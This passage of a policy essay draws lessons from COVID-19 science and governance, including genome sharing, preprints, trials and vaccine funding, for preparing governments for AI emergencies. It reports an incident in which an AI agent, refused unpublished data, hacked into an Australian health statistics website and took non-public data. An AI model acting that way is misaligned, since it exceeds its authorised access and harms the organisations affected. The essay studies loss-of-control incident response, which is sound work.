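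*SARS-CoV-2 detection by real-time RT-PCR* (Pillonel, Scherz and colleagues, 2020) points out that the WHO passed the protocol on but did not validate it. Laboratories around the world adopted it and checked it themselves. Researchers at Yale University found that one component did not quite match the virus, which made one of the tests less sensitive. Because the protocol was public, laboratories could change that component or use a different test.

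Moderna, an American biotechnology company, also benefited from older work. Its vaccine carries instructions for making the virus's spike protein, with two small changes that keep the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Researchers had developed those changes while studying MERS.

### GISAID and the open archives

Most laboratories later sent their genomes to GISAID, a nonprofit database that scientists had set up for influenza. Users must register and credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and they may not share the data with anyone who lacks access, as *Web Resources for SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Database, Annotation, Analysis and Variant Tracking* explains. GenBank and its European and Japanese partners let anyone download sequences anonymously and use them for any purpose.

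GISAID's restrictions probably encouraged scientists to share data. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* notes that open archives help public health only if scientists are comfortable uploading sequences to them. A laboratory in a poor country may fear that a richer one will publish its findings first, or that a company will profit from them. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for a similar reason, and the same dispute is delaying the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

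By March 2021, GISAID had more than 700,000 SARS-CoV-2 genomes from over 160 countries, according to *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021). *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing* reports that it later passed 16 million, about twice as many as GenBank, though many genomes are in both. GISAID's rules may not explain the whole difference, since influenza laboratories already knew GISAID, and its staff helped contributors with their records.

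The same rules made the data harder to use. *DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ) update report 2021* criticizes GISAID because it did not allow bulk downloads and could not store raw data. A dozen scientists told *Science* about unexplained interruptions in access and threatening legal letters (*Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*, 2021).

In March 2023, Crits-Christoph, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2023) found sequences on GISAID from swabs that Chinese researchers had taken at Wuhan's Huanan market. The records then disappeared. GISAID's *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) explains that records become temporarily invisible while contributors update them. A month later, a Science investigation quoted in Awesome Capital's *Control issues* (2023) found that GISAID's funding was unclear and that members of its advisory groups said they rarely met.

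The disputes have continued. Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve, accuses GISAID of rewriting history, including who first shared the genome, in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026). Chinese officials submitted sequences to GISAID on 9 January 2020, but GISAID's users could not see them until after Holmes posted his.

Scientists could publish a genome anywhere, but most of the data ended up in one database, so the network did have a centre. The database's managers could cut off other projects' access, and no government or scientific body could overrule them. Moving everything to the open archives would bring other risks. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* warns that governments could cut the archives' funding or block access in a political dispute.

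### Preprints

A preprint is a paper posted online before other scientists have reviewed it for a journal. During the SARS epidemic, scientists relied on journals, and 93% of the studies about the epidemic appeared only after it had ended, according to research cited in *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*.

*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley et al., 2021) counted more than 125,000 papers on COVID-19 by the end of October 2020, about a quarter of them preprints. The two main biomedical servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, hosted 10,232 of these preprints. bioRxiv had received 78 preprints about Zika during the whole 2015–2016 epidemic.

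By October, journals had published 21% of the COVID-19 preprints on the two servers, and more than 40% of those from January. The median wait between preprint and journal publication was 68 days, compared with 116 for preprints on other subjects. Both medians leave out papers that journals had not yet published, so the true waits were longer. Preprints therefore let other scientists read a typical paper at least two months earlier, although many were never good enough for a journal.

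Some preprints spread false claims. On 31 January 2020, a team in New Delhi reported an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new virus and HIV, which led many readers to suspect that someone had engineered the new virus. Other scientists showed that the sequences were common, and the team withdrew the paper within three days. By October, however, people had tweeted about it more than 16,000 times.

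The most tweeted preprint estimated that 50 to 85 times as many people in Santa Clara County, California, had been infected as official counts showed. This implied a much lower death rate, which opponents of restrictions cited in their arguments. Of 3,330 people in the study, 50 tested positive for antibodies. But the test's false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.7%, which would produce about 57 positive results even if nobody had been infected. The researchers posted a revised version two weeks later, with more data on the test's accuracy and a somewhat lower estimate.

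Peer review did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In May 2020 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a study linking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates in COVID-19 patients. The WHO paused its own trial of the drug in response. Outside scientists noticed implausible figures, the company that supplied the data refused to show it to auditors, and the journal retracted the paper after 13 days. In both cases critics found the problems because they could read the papers, but they could not check the company's data.

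### Hundreds of small drug trials

Finding an error in a paper takes one careful reader, whereas finding out whether a drug saves lives takes thousands of patients. If a share p of patients die with ordinary care and a share q die with the drug, the number a trial needs in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the drug lowers deaths from 20% to 15%, n is about 900.

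*Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* found that randomized trials registered by 3 April 2020 planned a median of 134 patients per group. A trial of that size would have about a one in five chance of detecting the effect in the example. Seven such trials could have detected it if they had tested the same drug in the same way and combined their patients.

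The United States had enough willing patients and doctors for large treatment trials, but nobody brought them together, so many trials were too small to give reliable results. Sacks and North (2021) examined 200 randomized American trials registered by August 2020. For common types of drug, the individual trials had less than a 25% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths. Combining all the trials of each type into one would have raised that chance to over 98%.

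Estimates of how much trial effort was wasted depend on the standard used to judge the trials. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration found in 2021 that only about 5% of trial arms worldwide were both randomized and large enough. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials* rated 29.9% of early trials as informative, and the most common design problem it identified was that patients or doctors knew who was getting the drug. That matters less when the outcome is death, and the most useful trial of 2020 was also run this way.

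Many researchers also studied the same question. By May 2021 they had registered 418 studies involving hydroxychloroquine, although large trials had found by summer 2020 that it did not help hospitalized patients. Some repetition helps check the first result, but hundreds of small studies are a poor way to do that.

### RECOVERY

Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations asked hospitals to put patients into a few priority trials instead of giving them unproven drugs. Taking part in RECOVERY was little work for busy doctors, who entered a few details online before a computer randomly assigned each patient to ordinary care alone or with one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether patients were still alive after 28 days. By June, the trial had more than 11,000 patients in about 175 hospitals.

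On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and they posted a preprint six days later. In the final results, 29.3% of patients on ventilators died with the drug and 41.4% without it, so doctors saved about one life for every eight ventilated patients they treated. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, 23.3% died with the drug and 26.2% without it. The drug did not help patients who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator. A small trial could have missed the benefit or failed to show which patients should get the drug.

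The WHO showed that combining small trials could also work. Its September 2020 analysis of seven trials, with 1,703 critically ill patients in total, confirmed the benefit of steroids, although 1,007 of those patients came from RECOVERY.

The UK, which ran the RECOVERY trial, also built a contact-tracing service that bypassed local experts. For RECOVERY, however, national authorities chose the questions and let hospitals enrol patients as part of their normal work. South Korea had organized testing similarly. Choosing drugs centrally risked picking useless ones, and most of RECOVERY's early candidates did fail. The trial reduced that risk by testing several drugs at once.

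### Public money for vaccines

Vaccine development combined open science with large public spending. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities fund, paid for Moderna's first trial batch, according to Moderna's *Phase 3 study of 30,000 subjects expected to begin in July 2020*. In April 2020 the US government awarded Moderna up to $483 million, according to the company's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020). The government added up to $472 million in July and ordered 100 million doses for up to $1.5 billion in August, four months before regulators authorized the vaccine.

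Companies normally wait for trial results before paying for mass production, because most vaccine candidates fail. The US programme Operation Warp Speed took on much of that risk so that factories could start early. By then, laboratories around the world were developing more than 120 candidates. The programme backed six main ones, based on three different technologies, so that one failure would not leave the country without a vaccine. Moderna's vaccine was 94.1% effective against symptomatic disease in preliminary results from its large trial, according to NIH's *Peer-reviewed report on Moderna COVID-19 vaccine publishes* (2020). Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but it had a US order worth $1.95 billion, and its German partner BioNTech received a government grant.

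The network shared information well because sharing it didn't use it up. A thousand laboratories could work from Zhang's genome sequence of the virus at the same time, and each could publish corrections. But patients and factories were scarce, and a hospital that put its patients into a weak trial had fewer left for a strong one. Few researchers had a reason to give up their own trial for someone else's, so someone with money or authority had to choose which trials came first.

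## Who would handle an AI emergency today?

If an AI company's system caused an emergency, the company would probably be the first to know. Most governments would respond with plans written for cyberattacks. China has added AI to its national emergency plan, and the United States has forced a company to withdraw two models. No international official has the power to declare an AI emergency, as the head of the WHO does for health emergencies. The table shows who would have the information and authority at each stage, as of December 2026.

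| Stage | Who has the information | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The AI company, and sometimes the victim | The company; governments test some models before release |
| Warning | The company, once it has investigated | The company, unless a reporting law applies |
| Decision | Companies, cyber agencies and AI institutes, each with a part | Ministers, usually those responsible for cyber security |
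| Containment | The company and its data centres | The company, and the government of the country where it operates |
| Public communication | Companies and affected organizations | Each speaks for itself; ministers speak for the government |

### Detection

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian government health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public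 models usually have.

The direct harm was small. The website held totals rather than patients' records, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. But Australia's security agencies had not noticed the break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI's staff reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

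Governments also look for dangerous abilities before a model does any harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Such a test can show a government that a model can break into networks, but it can't detect a copy of the model doing so outside the test.

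In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Early access might not have helped with the Medicare breach, because companies use their models internally before releasing them, and an agent could cause harm before the 30 days begin.

Chinese companies must register public-facing AI services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that these rules mostly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. Official guidance also recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or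 carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

### Warning

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

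That was 97 days after the breach. For the first 83 days, OpenAI either had not found the breach or had not reported it. The government took the other 14. Albanese fairly said the company had taken "way too long", but a faster-moving incident could have done a great deal of damage in the time the government took.

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply. The code's deadlines include two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches (Zhang et al.). Article 73 of the Act separately covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as medical devices. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an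 imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A reporting deadline helps only once the company knows what has happened. If OpenAI had told Australia within five days of 12 August, the government would have heard 24 days sooner, but still 59 days after the breach. The EU's rules also require companies to report to European officials, not to the government of the country where the agent broke in.

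In November 2026, the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not rapidly report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The two presidents discussed AI again in November, and Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The channel could help officials in one country find out whether an attack from the other was deliberate. Its usefulness will depend on whether officials in the other country know, since a company may not yet have told them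 what its agent did.

### Decision

Australia's emergency framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a plan, but AI is not one of the hazards. Before the Medicare breach, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors warned in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that officials could treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. An AI system that coached someone through making a biological weapon would affect none of these. The minister for cyber security might still lead the response, advised by the wrong experts.

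The Medicare breach did fit the definition, because the agent broke into a computer system, but the response was still slow. The prime minister's department (PM&C) began a review on the day Albanese announced the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, responsibilities and ways of sharing information were good enough for an AI-driven cyber incident.

The resulting report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, found that the procedures for handling incidents suited malicious attacks but not a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. Adding AI to the list of hazards would settle who leads, but it would not help much if the staff who open the first email see only a routine software weakness.

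The United States has had a national plan for cyber incidents since 2016, and its cyber security agency, CISA, published a draft update in December 2024. Matthews, in *US's nationwise response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, explains that a special group would coordinate federal agencies in a major incident. The FBI would lead efforts to investigate and counter the threat, CISA would help the affected organizations, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information about the threat.

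The American plan rates incidents on a scale from zero to five. Level zero, "white", is an unconfirmed or insignificant incident. Level five, "black", is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Because the scale is based on consequences, officials don't have to establish whether AI was involved before they respond. But the plan is for cyber incidents, so an AI-assisted biological attack would raise the same question as in Australia about who leads.

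In Britain, the problem begins with how officials rank risks. The confidential assessment behind the public risk register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The register also classes AI as a chronic risk that makes other dangers worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that nobody can confidently estimate how likely a new kind of AI failure is. They also found no organisation responsible for working out what capabilities each British department would need in an AI crisis.

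China has gone further on paper. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that provide generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law:

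- Prevention and preparedness, before anything goes wrong.
- Monitoring and early warning.
- Response and rescue.
- Recovery and reconstruction, including a review of what the company did.

Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but that may overstate its readiness. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for catastrophic risks are underdeveloped, and they want regulators to make developers commit to specific safety measures they would take if their models became dangerous enough. Still, a national plan that names AI establishes that the emergency system should handle an AI disaster, which Australia's framework leaves open.

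### Containment

The company that runs a model can usually stop it fastest, by cutting off users' access or switching the model off. A government can order this if it has the legal power and the company is within its jurisdiction.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the technology that foreigners can obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis in which these events amount to a licensing system in practice.

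So the American government can act quickly against a company on its own territory, but it is harder to tell how well officials would judge when to act. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the access framework, according to The Information. Without those details, outsiders cannot know what would lead officials to withdraw a model, or what a company would have to do to have it restored.

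Other countries have fewer options. Australia closed the Medicare website and moved the data to more secure systems, but OpenAI and its computers were abroad. Albanese raised the matter by phone with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Grundy and Sadler want the government to agree in advance with AI companies and data centres on who can restrict a model, undo an update or isolate a system. They also want the critical infrastructure law, which allows emergency assistance in some cases, to clearly cover large AI data centres in Australia.

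Even the United States could not easily withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. Once people have copies, neither the developer nor its government can switch them all off. Officials would then have to act on the computers running the model or protect the systems it might attack.

### Public communication

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft had a day-long outage and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The bank JPMorgan Chase had a cybersecurity incident involving customer data, and other incidents affected Apple and internal systems at the National Security Agency. So many incidents in one week made people suspect AI or a coordinated attack. Officials said they had no evidence that the incidents as a whole were coordinated or malicious, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

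AI may still have contributed indirectly, because organizations are hurrying to fix software flaws that AI has found, and a hasty fix can break a system. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of repair. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organizations must fix flaws "at machine speed" and risk an outage, or wait and risk an attack. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, described the week as a mixture of attacks and outages.

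Each organization could explain its own incident, but ruling out a common cause required information from all of them. Collecting it takes time, and the public wants an answer at once. If officials had blamed AI in the first hours, they would probably have been wrong. If they had ruled it out and later found a shared attack, people would have had less reason to believe their next statement. It would have been safer to say which systems had failed, what people should do, and when officials expected to know more.

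In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese spoke publicly two days after OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing. Until then, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done. Ministers at first published only the review's 18 recommendations. Albanese suggested that they held back the full report for national security reasons. Australia's cyber security centre has published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing them.

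### Planning without predictions

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments stop trying to rank AI emergencies by likelihood. Governments would instead imagine many different emergencies and identify the capabilities each would require. Defence planners already work this way, and the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 scenarios to draw up a list of emergency capabilities in the 2000s. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards capabilities for dealing with it.

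To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios systematically. They picked three yes-or-no questions for each of four types of threat, which were loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers to three such questions can combine in eight ways, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination. Where several fitted, they chose the most severe.

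They then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. A rater first asks three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario, which the researchers call gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?

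The rater also scores the capability from 1 to 3 on how much it would help and on how much it would harm others. A government can then pick a rule for setting priorities and count the scenarios in which each capability meets that rule. The table shows the five rules in the pilot.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
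| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | As in the previous row, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's survival |

In the pilot, institutional mobilization (getting the responsible bodies to act) and joint international action came first under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start with them before deciding which risks it cares about most. The raters also judged that a government could not reliably improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities during a crisis and would have to prepare them in advance. Loss of control was the hardest case. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were each necessary to avoid failure.

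The researchers stress that their findings are tentative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. A complete assessment across all 28 scenarios would need 1,820 judgements from each rater, and the pilot covered at most a fifth of them. They call their evidence "underpowered", hold the ranking "lightly" and do not claim that their scenarios are representative. They also did the rating themselves, and a panel of outside experts might rate the capabilities differently.

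The rules' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. Any capability that passes "do no harm" in a scenario also passes "no regret", and any that passes "worst case" also passes "no substitute". Four of the five rules count capabilities that help only partly, which favours general ones such as coordination that are of some use in almost every crisis.

The ranking changed when only decisive capabilities counted. Institutional mobilization was decisive in 4% of scenarios (about one of 28), while cutting off a deployed AI system was decisive in 32% (about nine). Coordination might therefore be useful in nearly every emergency without being enough to end one, and a government that prepared only to coordinate would still need a way to stop the system.

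Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check in advance that officials know whom to call at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps are inexpensive. The Medicare breach is better evidence for them than the pilot's numbers, because OpenAI wrote to a public inbox and the government's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear.

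## Which lessons of COVID-19 carry over to an AI emergency?

The lessons that carry over best are about how officials and organizations behave, such as when they ignore a warning or compete for scarce supplies. Lessons about closing borders and learning from other governments' results carry over less well, because software can spread in minutes. Whether decisions should be centralized depends largely on the task. Many independent teams are more likely than one to find a fix, but the more places that have to contain a threat, the more likely one of them will fail.

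### COVID-19, the financial crisis and WannaCry

Researchers began comparing COVID-19 with AI risks in the first months of the pandemic. Krakovna (2020) argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that gradual progress in AI would give institutions time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. COVID-19 offered the same opportunities, and most institutions wasted them. An update to the post notes that governments reacted faster to later variants, so they may improve with practice, at least when the warnings are of a familiar kind. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* recommends that American AI policy borrow from pandemic preparedness.

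The most detailed comparison comes from the London think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare COVID-19 with the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. They call the response to the financial crisis interventionist. Central banks and finance ministries rescued banks, and governments then created the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on bank capital. They think this worked because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it spread, and existing institutions had the authority to act quickly.

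WannaCry was malware that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies led the first response and shared information informally with the UK's new National Cyber Security Centre. On the first evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Wilkinson and colleagues call this a networked response.

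They describe the global response to COVID-19 as improvised and call it "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and which experts to trust, the WHO could not enforce its rules, and countries put their own vaccine supplies first. The pandemic led to "little or no durable international architecture" for handling similar threats.

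These criticisms are mostly fair, but they concern whether a crisis led to lasting rules, not whether the response saved lives. A government could protect its people well without leaving a treaty behind. Even on lasting international rules, COVID-19 looks no worse than WannaCry. Since COVID-19, governments have amended the International Health Regulations and adopted the Pandemic Agreement, though the agreement is not yet in force. The report itself says WannaCry "produced minimal international governance" because no institution had jurisdiction, and counts it as a success mainly because Britain reorganized its cyber response.

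The three crises also differed in difficulty. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before WannaCry exploited it, whereas nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020. An informal network that handled WannaCry well might not cope with a threat that has no ready solution. One drawback of the financial response was that poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules.

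### Arguments for and against polycentric AI governance

Several recent works argue for polycentric governance of AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that state planning fails when it suppresses local practical knowledge. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) predicts that overlapping jurisdictions will find locally effective rules sooner, and adds that the whole system is harder to capture when many bodies hold a veto. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) warns against concentrating oversight in "a single fragile layer", a phrase that fairly describes Sweden's reliance on one agency in 2020.

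*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the more limited case that countries should coordinate to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power, while societies experiment with other matters.

These arguments are mainly about making rules over months or years. In an emergency, a veto that prevents abuse can also block a necessary shutdown. In Wuhan, hospital heads had to approve direct reports to Beijing, which delayed the warning. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want a recognized authority that can bypass vetoes during a crisis.

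Critics of the present arrangements see risks in acting separately. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that nobody has authority over all the AI companies, cloud providers, regulators and infrastructure operators that would have to respond. If each makes its own plan, they may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. Better coordination within one country might not be enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that once copies of a system are running in several countries, no single country could manage a major incident without help or without violating other countries' sovereignty.

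Mengesha's solution is less centralized than the criticism suggests, because each organization would still make its own decisions. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios, and companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. Some organizations might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. This is close to polycentric governance with better shared rules, so the two sides disagree more about how firmly to bind the decision centres than about how many there should be.

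In March 2021, German states agreed on a threshold for restoring COVID-19 restrictions, but several ignored it until parliament made it law. A registry of voluntary AI emergency plans could fail in the same way, especially since Mengesha expects companies to resist written triggers that limit their freedom to compete.

### How an AI emergency would differ from a pandemic

AI emergencies vary more than pandemics do. If someone used AI to make a dangerous virus, the outbreak would still spread from person to person, so most of the evidence from COVID-19 would apply directly. The table mainly covers emergencies in which harm spreads through computers.

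| Feature | COVID-19 | AI emergency spreading through computers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Early infections doubled every few days | Possibly minutes or hours |
| Who can act | Governments, hospitals and the public | A few AI companies and cloud providers, and whoever runs the affected systems |
| Visibility | Sick people went to hospital | The evidence may exist only in a company's records |
| Adaptation | The virus mutated but could not plan | Attackers, and perhaps AI systems, can respond to defences |
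| Borders | Closing them early could keep the virus out | They barely slow software but limit what each government can do |
| Trial and error | Weeks or months for useful results | Perhaps no time, though engineers can test fixes on copies |

WannaCry gives an idea of how fast an AI emergency could spread. If it had started on one computer and grown at a steady rate to 200,000 computers in a day, infections would have doubled about every 80 minutes and multiplied by 64 in an eight-hour night. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. Shostack and Dykstra (2024), in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, warn that defenders may not get the three months' notice that Americans had before COVID-19 took hold.

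If an AI emergency moves fast enough, a national cabinet and a council of regional leaders would both be too slow to respond. The useful precedent is deciding in advance who may act without asking permission, as Taiwan did after SARS. An engineer on night duty at a cloud provider, for example, might need the authority to disconnect a customer. People will sometimes use such authority by mistake, so they also need a quick way to undo the decision.

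The number of governments may matter less in an AI emergency than it did in the pandemic. A company that runs the only copies of a model can switch them all off, which centralizes the decision even if nobody planned it, but no single actor can do so once thousands of people have downloaded the model. Neither situation closely resembles a federation or a unitary state.

The case for openness is weaker when a threat can adapt to what is published. When Edward Holmes published the virus's genome, every laboratory could use it, and publication gave the virus no advantage. But details of a software flaw help attackers as well as defenders until people have installed a fix. Scientists' habit of publishing immediately is therefore a poor model for some AI emergencies, and sharing within a trusted group may be better.

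Just Security's *What the Pandemic Tells Us About the State of U.S. Cybersecurity* points out that a government can try to deter a hostile state or a criminal with threats, but not a virus. Reducing its own vulnerability works against both human attackers and viruses.

Recovery from a cyberattack may be faster than recovery from a pandemic, provided the hardware survives. Shostack and Dykstra point out that large software companies can already send users fixes quickly, and that owners can often restore a damaged machine. An attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco wiped 30,000 computers, but the company could reinstall their software.

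One of the main arguments for decentralization is that governments can learn from one another's trial and error, but this argument is weaker when they have less time. American states needed three to five weeks to learn even rough lessons from one another's restrictions. Mengesha thinks learning by doing may be infeasible in an AI emergency because the harm could be severe and the time short. Different responses would still make it less likely that every government makes the same mistake, but governments might not have time to copy the best one.

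### When one success is enough and when one failure spoils the result

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished tasks in which the best single contribution determines the result for everyone (best shot) from tasks in which the worst one does (weakest link). Finding a vaccine is close to a best-shot task. Keeping a virus out of an island with ten ports is a weakest-link task, since a lapse at one port is enough to let it in.

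Suppose that n independent teams each have a chance p of finding a solution. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A single central team would need an 89% chance of success to do as well. But if ten jurisdictions must all contain a threat, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all succeed is 0.9^10, or 35%. To raise it to 90%, each jurisdiction would have to be about 99% reliable.

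Both results assume independence, but teams often share a mistake because they use the same data, software or advice. Let s be the chance of a shared mistake that makes everyone fail, and keep each team's overall chance of success at p. The chance that at least one team succeeds becomes

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − s))^n]

For containment, with each jurisdiction's overall reliability fixed at q, the chance that all succeed is

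(1 − s) × (q/(1 − s))^n

The middle column below uses s = 50% for the teams and s = 5% for the jurisdictions. The last column assumes that the teams all succeed or fail together, and that the jurisdictions do too.

| Result | No shared mistakes | Some shared mistakes | Identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten teams finds a solution | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| All ten jurisdictions contain the threat | 35% | 55% | 90% |

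Shared mistakes make a solution less likely because ten teams with the same blind spot are little better than one. If they replace separate mistakes, they also make complete containment more likely, because failures that would have happened at different times now happen together. But if a 20% risk of a common flaw is added to the jurisdictions' existing risks, the chance of containment falls from 35% to 28%. A shared mistake also causes all ten jurisdictions to fail at once, so none can help the others.

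In a weakest-link task, where every jurisdiction must succeed, a well-prepared country may protect itself best by helping a badly prepared one. If nine jurisdictions are each 99% reliable and a tenth is only 50% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is 46%. Raising the tenth to 90% would increase that chance to 82%, while making the other nine perfect would increase it only to 50%.

Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute too little to best-shot tasks, where only the best effort counts, because each can wait for someone else to succeed. The problem is milder in weakest-link tasks, where the smallest contribution determines the result, because anyone who does too little also worsens the result for themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Governments may therefore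 have to pay several teams to look for a solution, as the United States did with COVID-19 vaccines.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same ideas to computer security. In a weakest-link system, reliability depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to the cost of taking care, so adding participants tends to make the system less reliable. Varian shows that a legal standard of care can solve this problem if anyone who falls below it must pay for the damage. In an AI emergency, this result would support setting a common minimum standard for cloud providers rather than letting each provider choose its own.

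### Five tasks in an AI emergency

**Detection** is mostly a best-shot task, since one good warning can alert everyone. Independent testers, companies and victims should all be able to raise the alarm. But if ten detectors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one is about 40%, so alarms need to be checked quickly. The detectors may also be less independent than they seem. In December 2019, several disease-news services relied on the same leaked notices from Wuhan. Outside testers who see only what an AI company shows them could similarly miss the same problems as the company.

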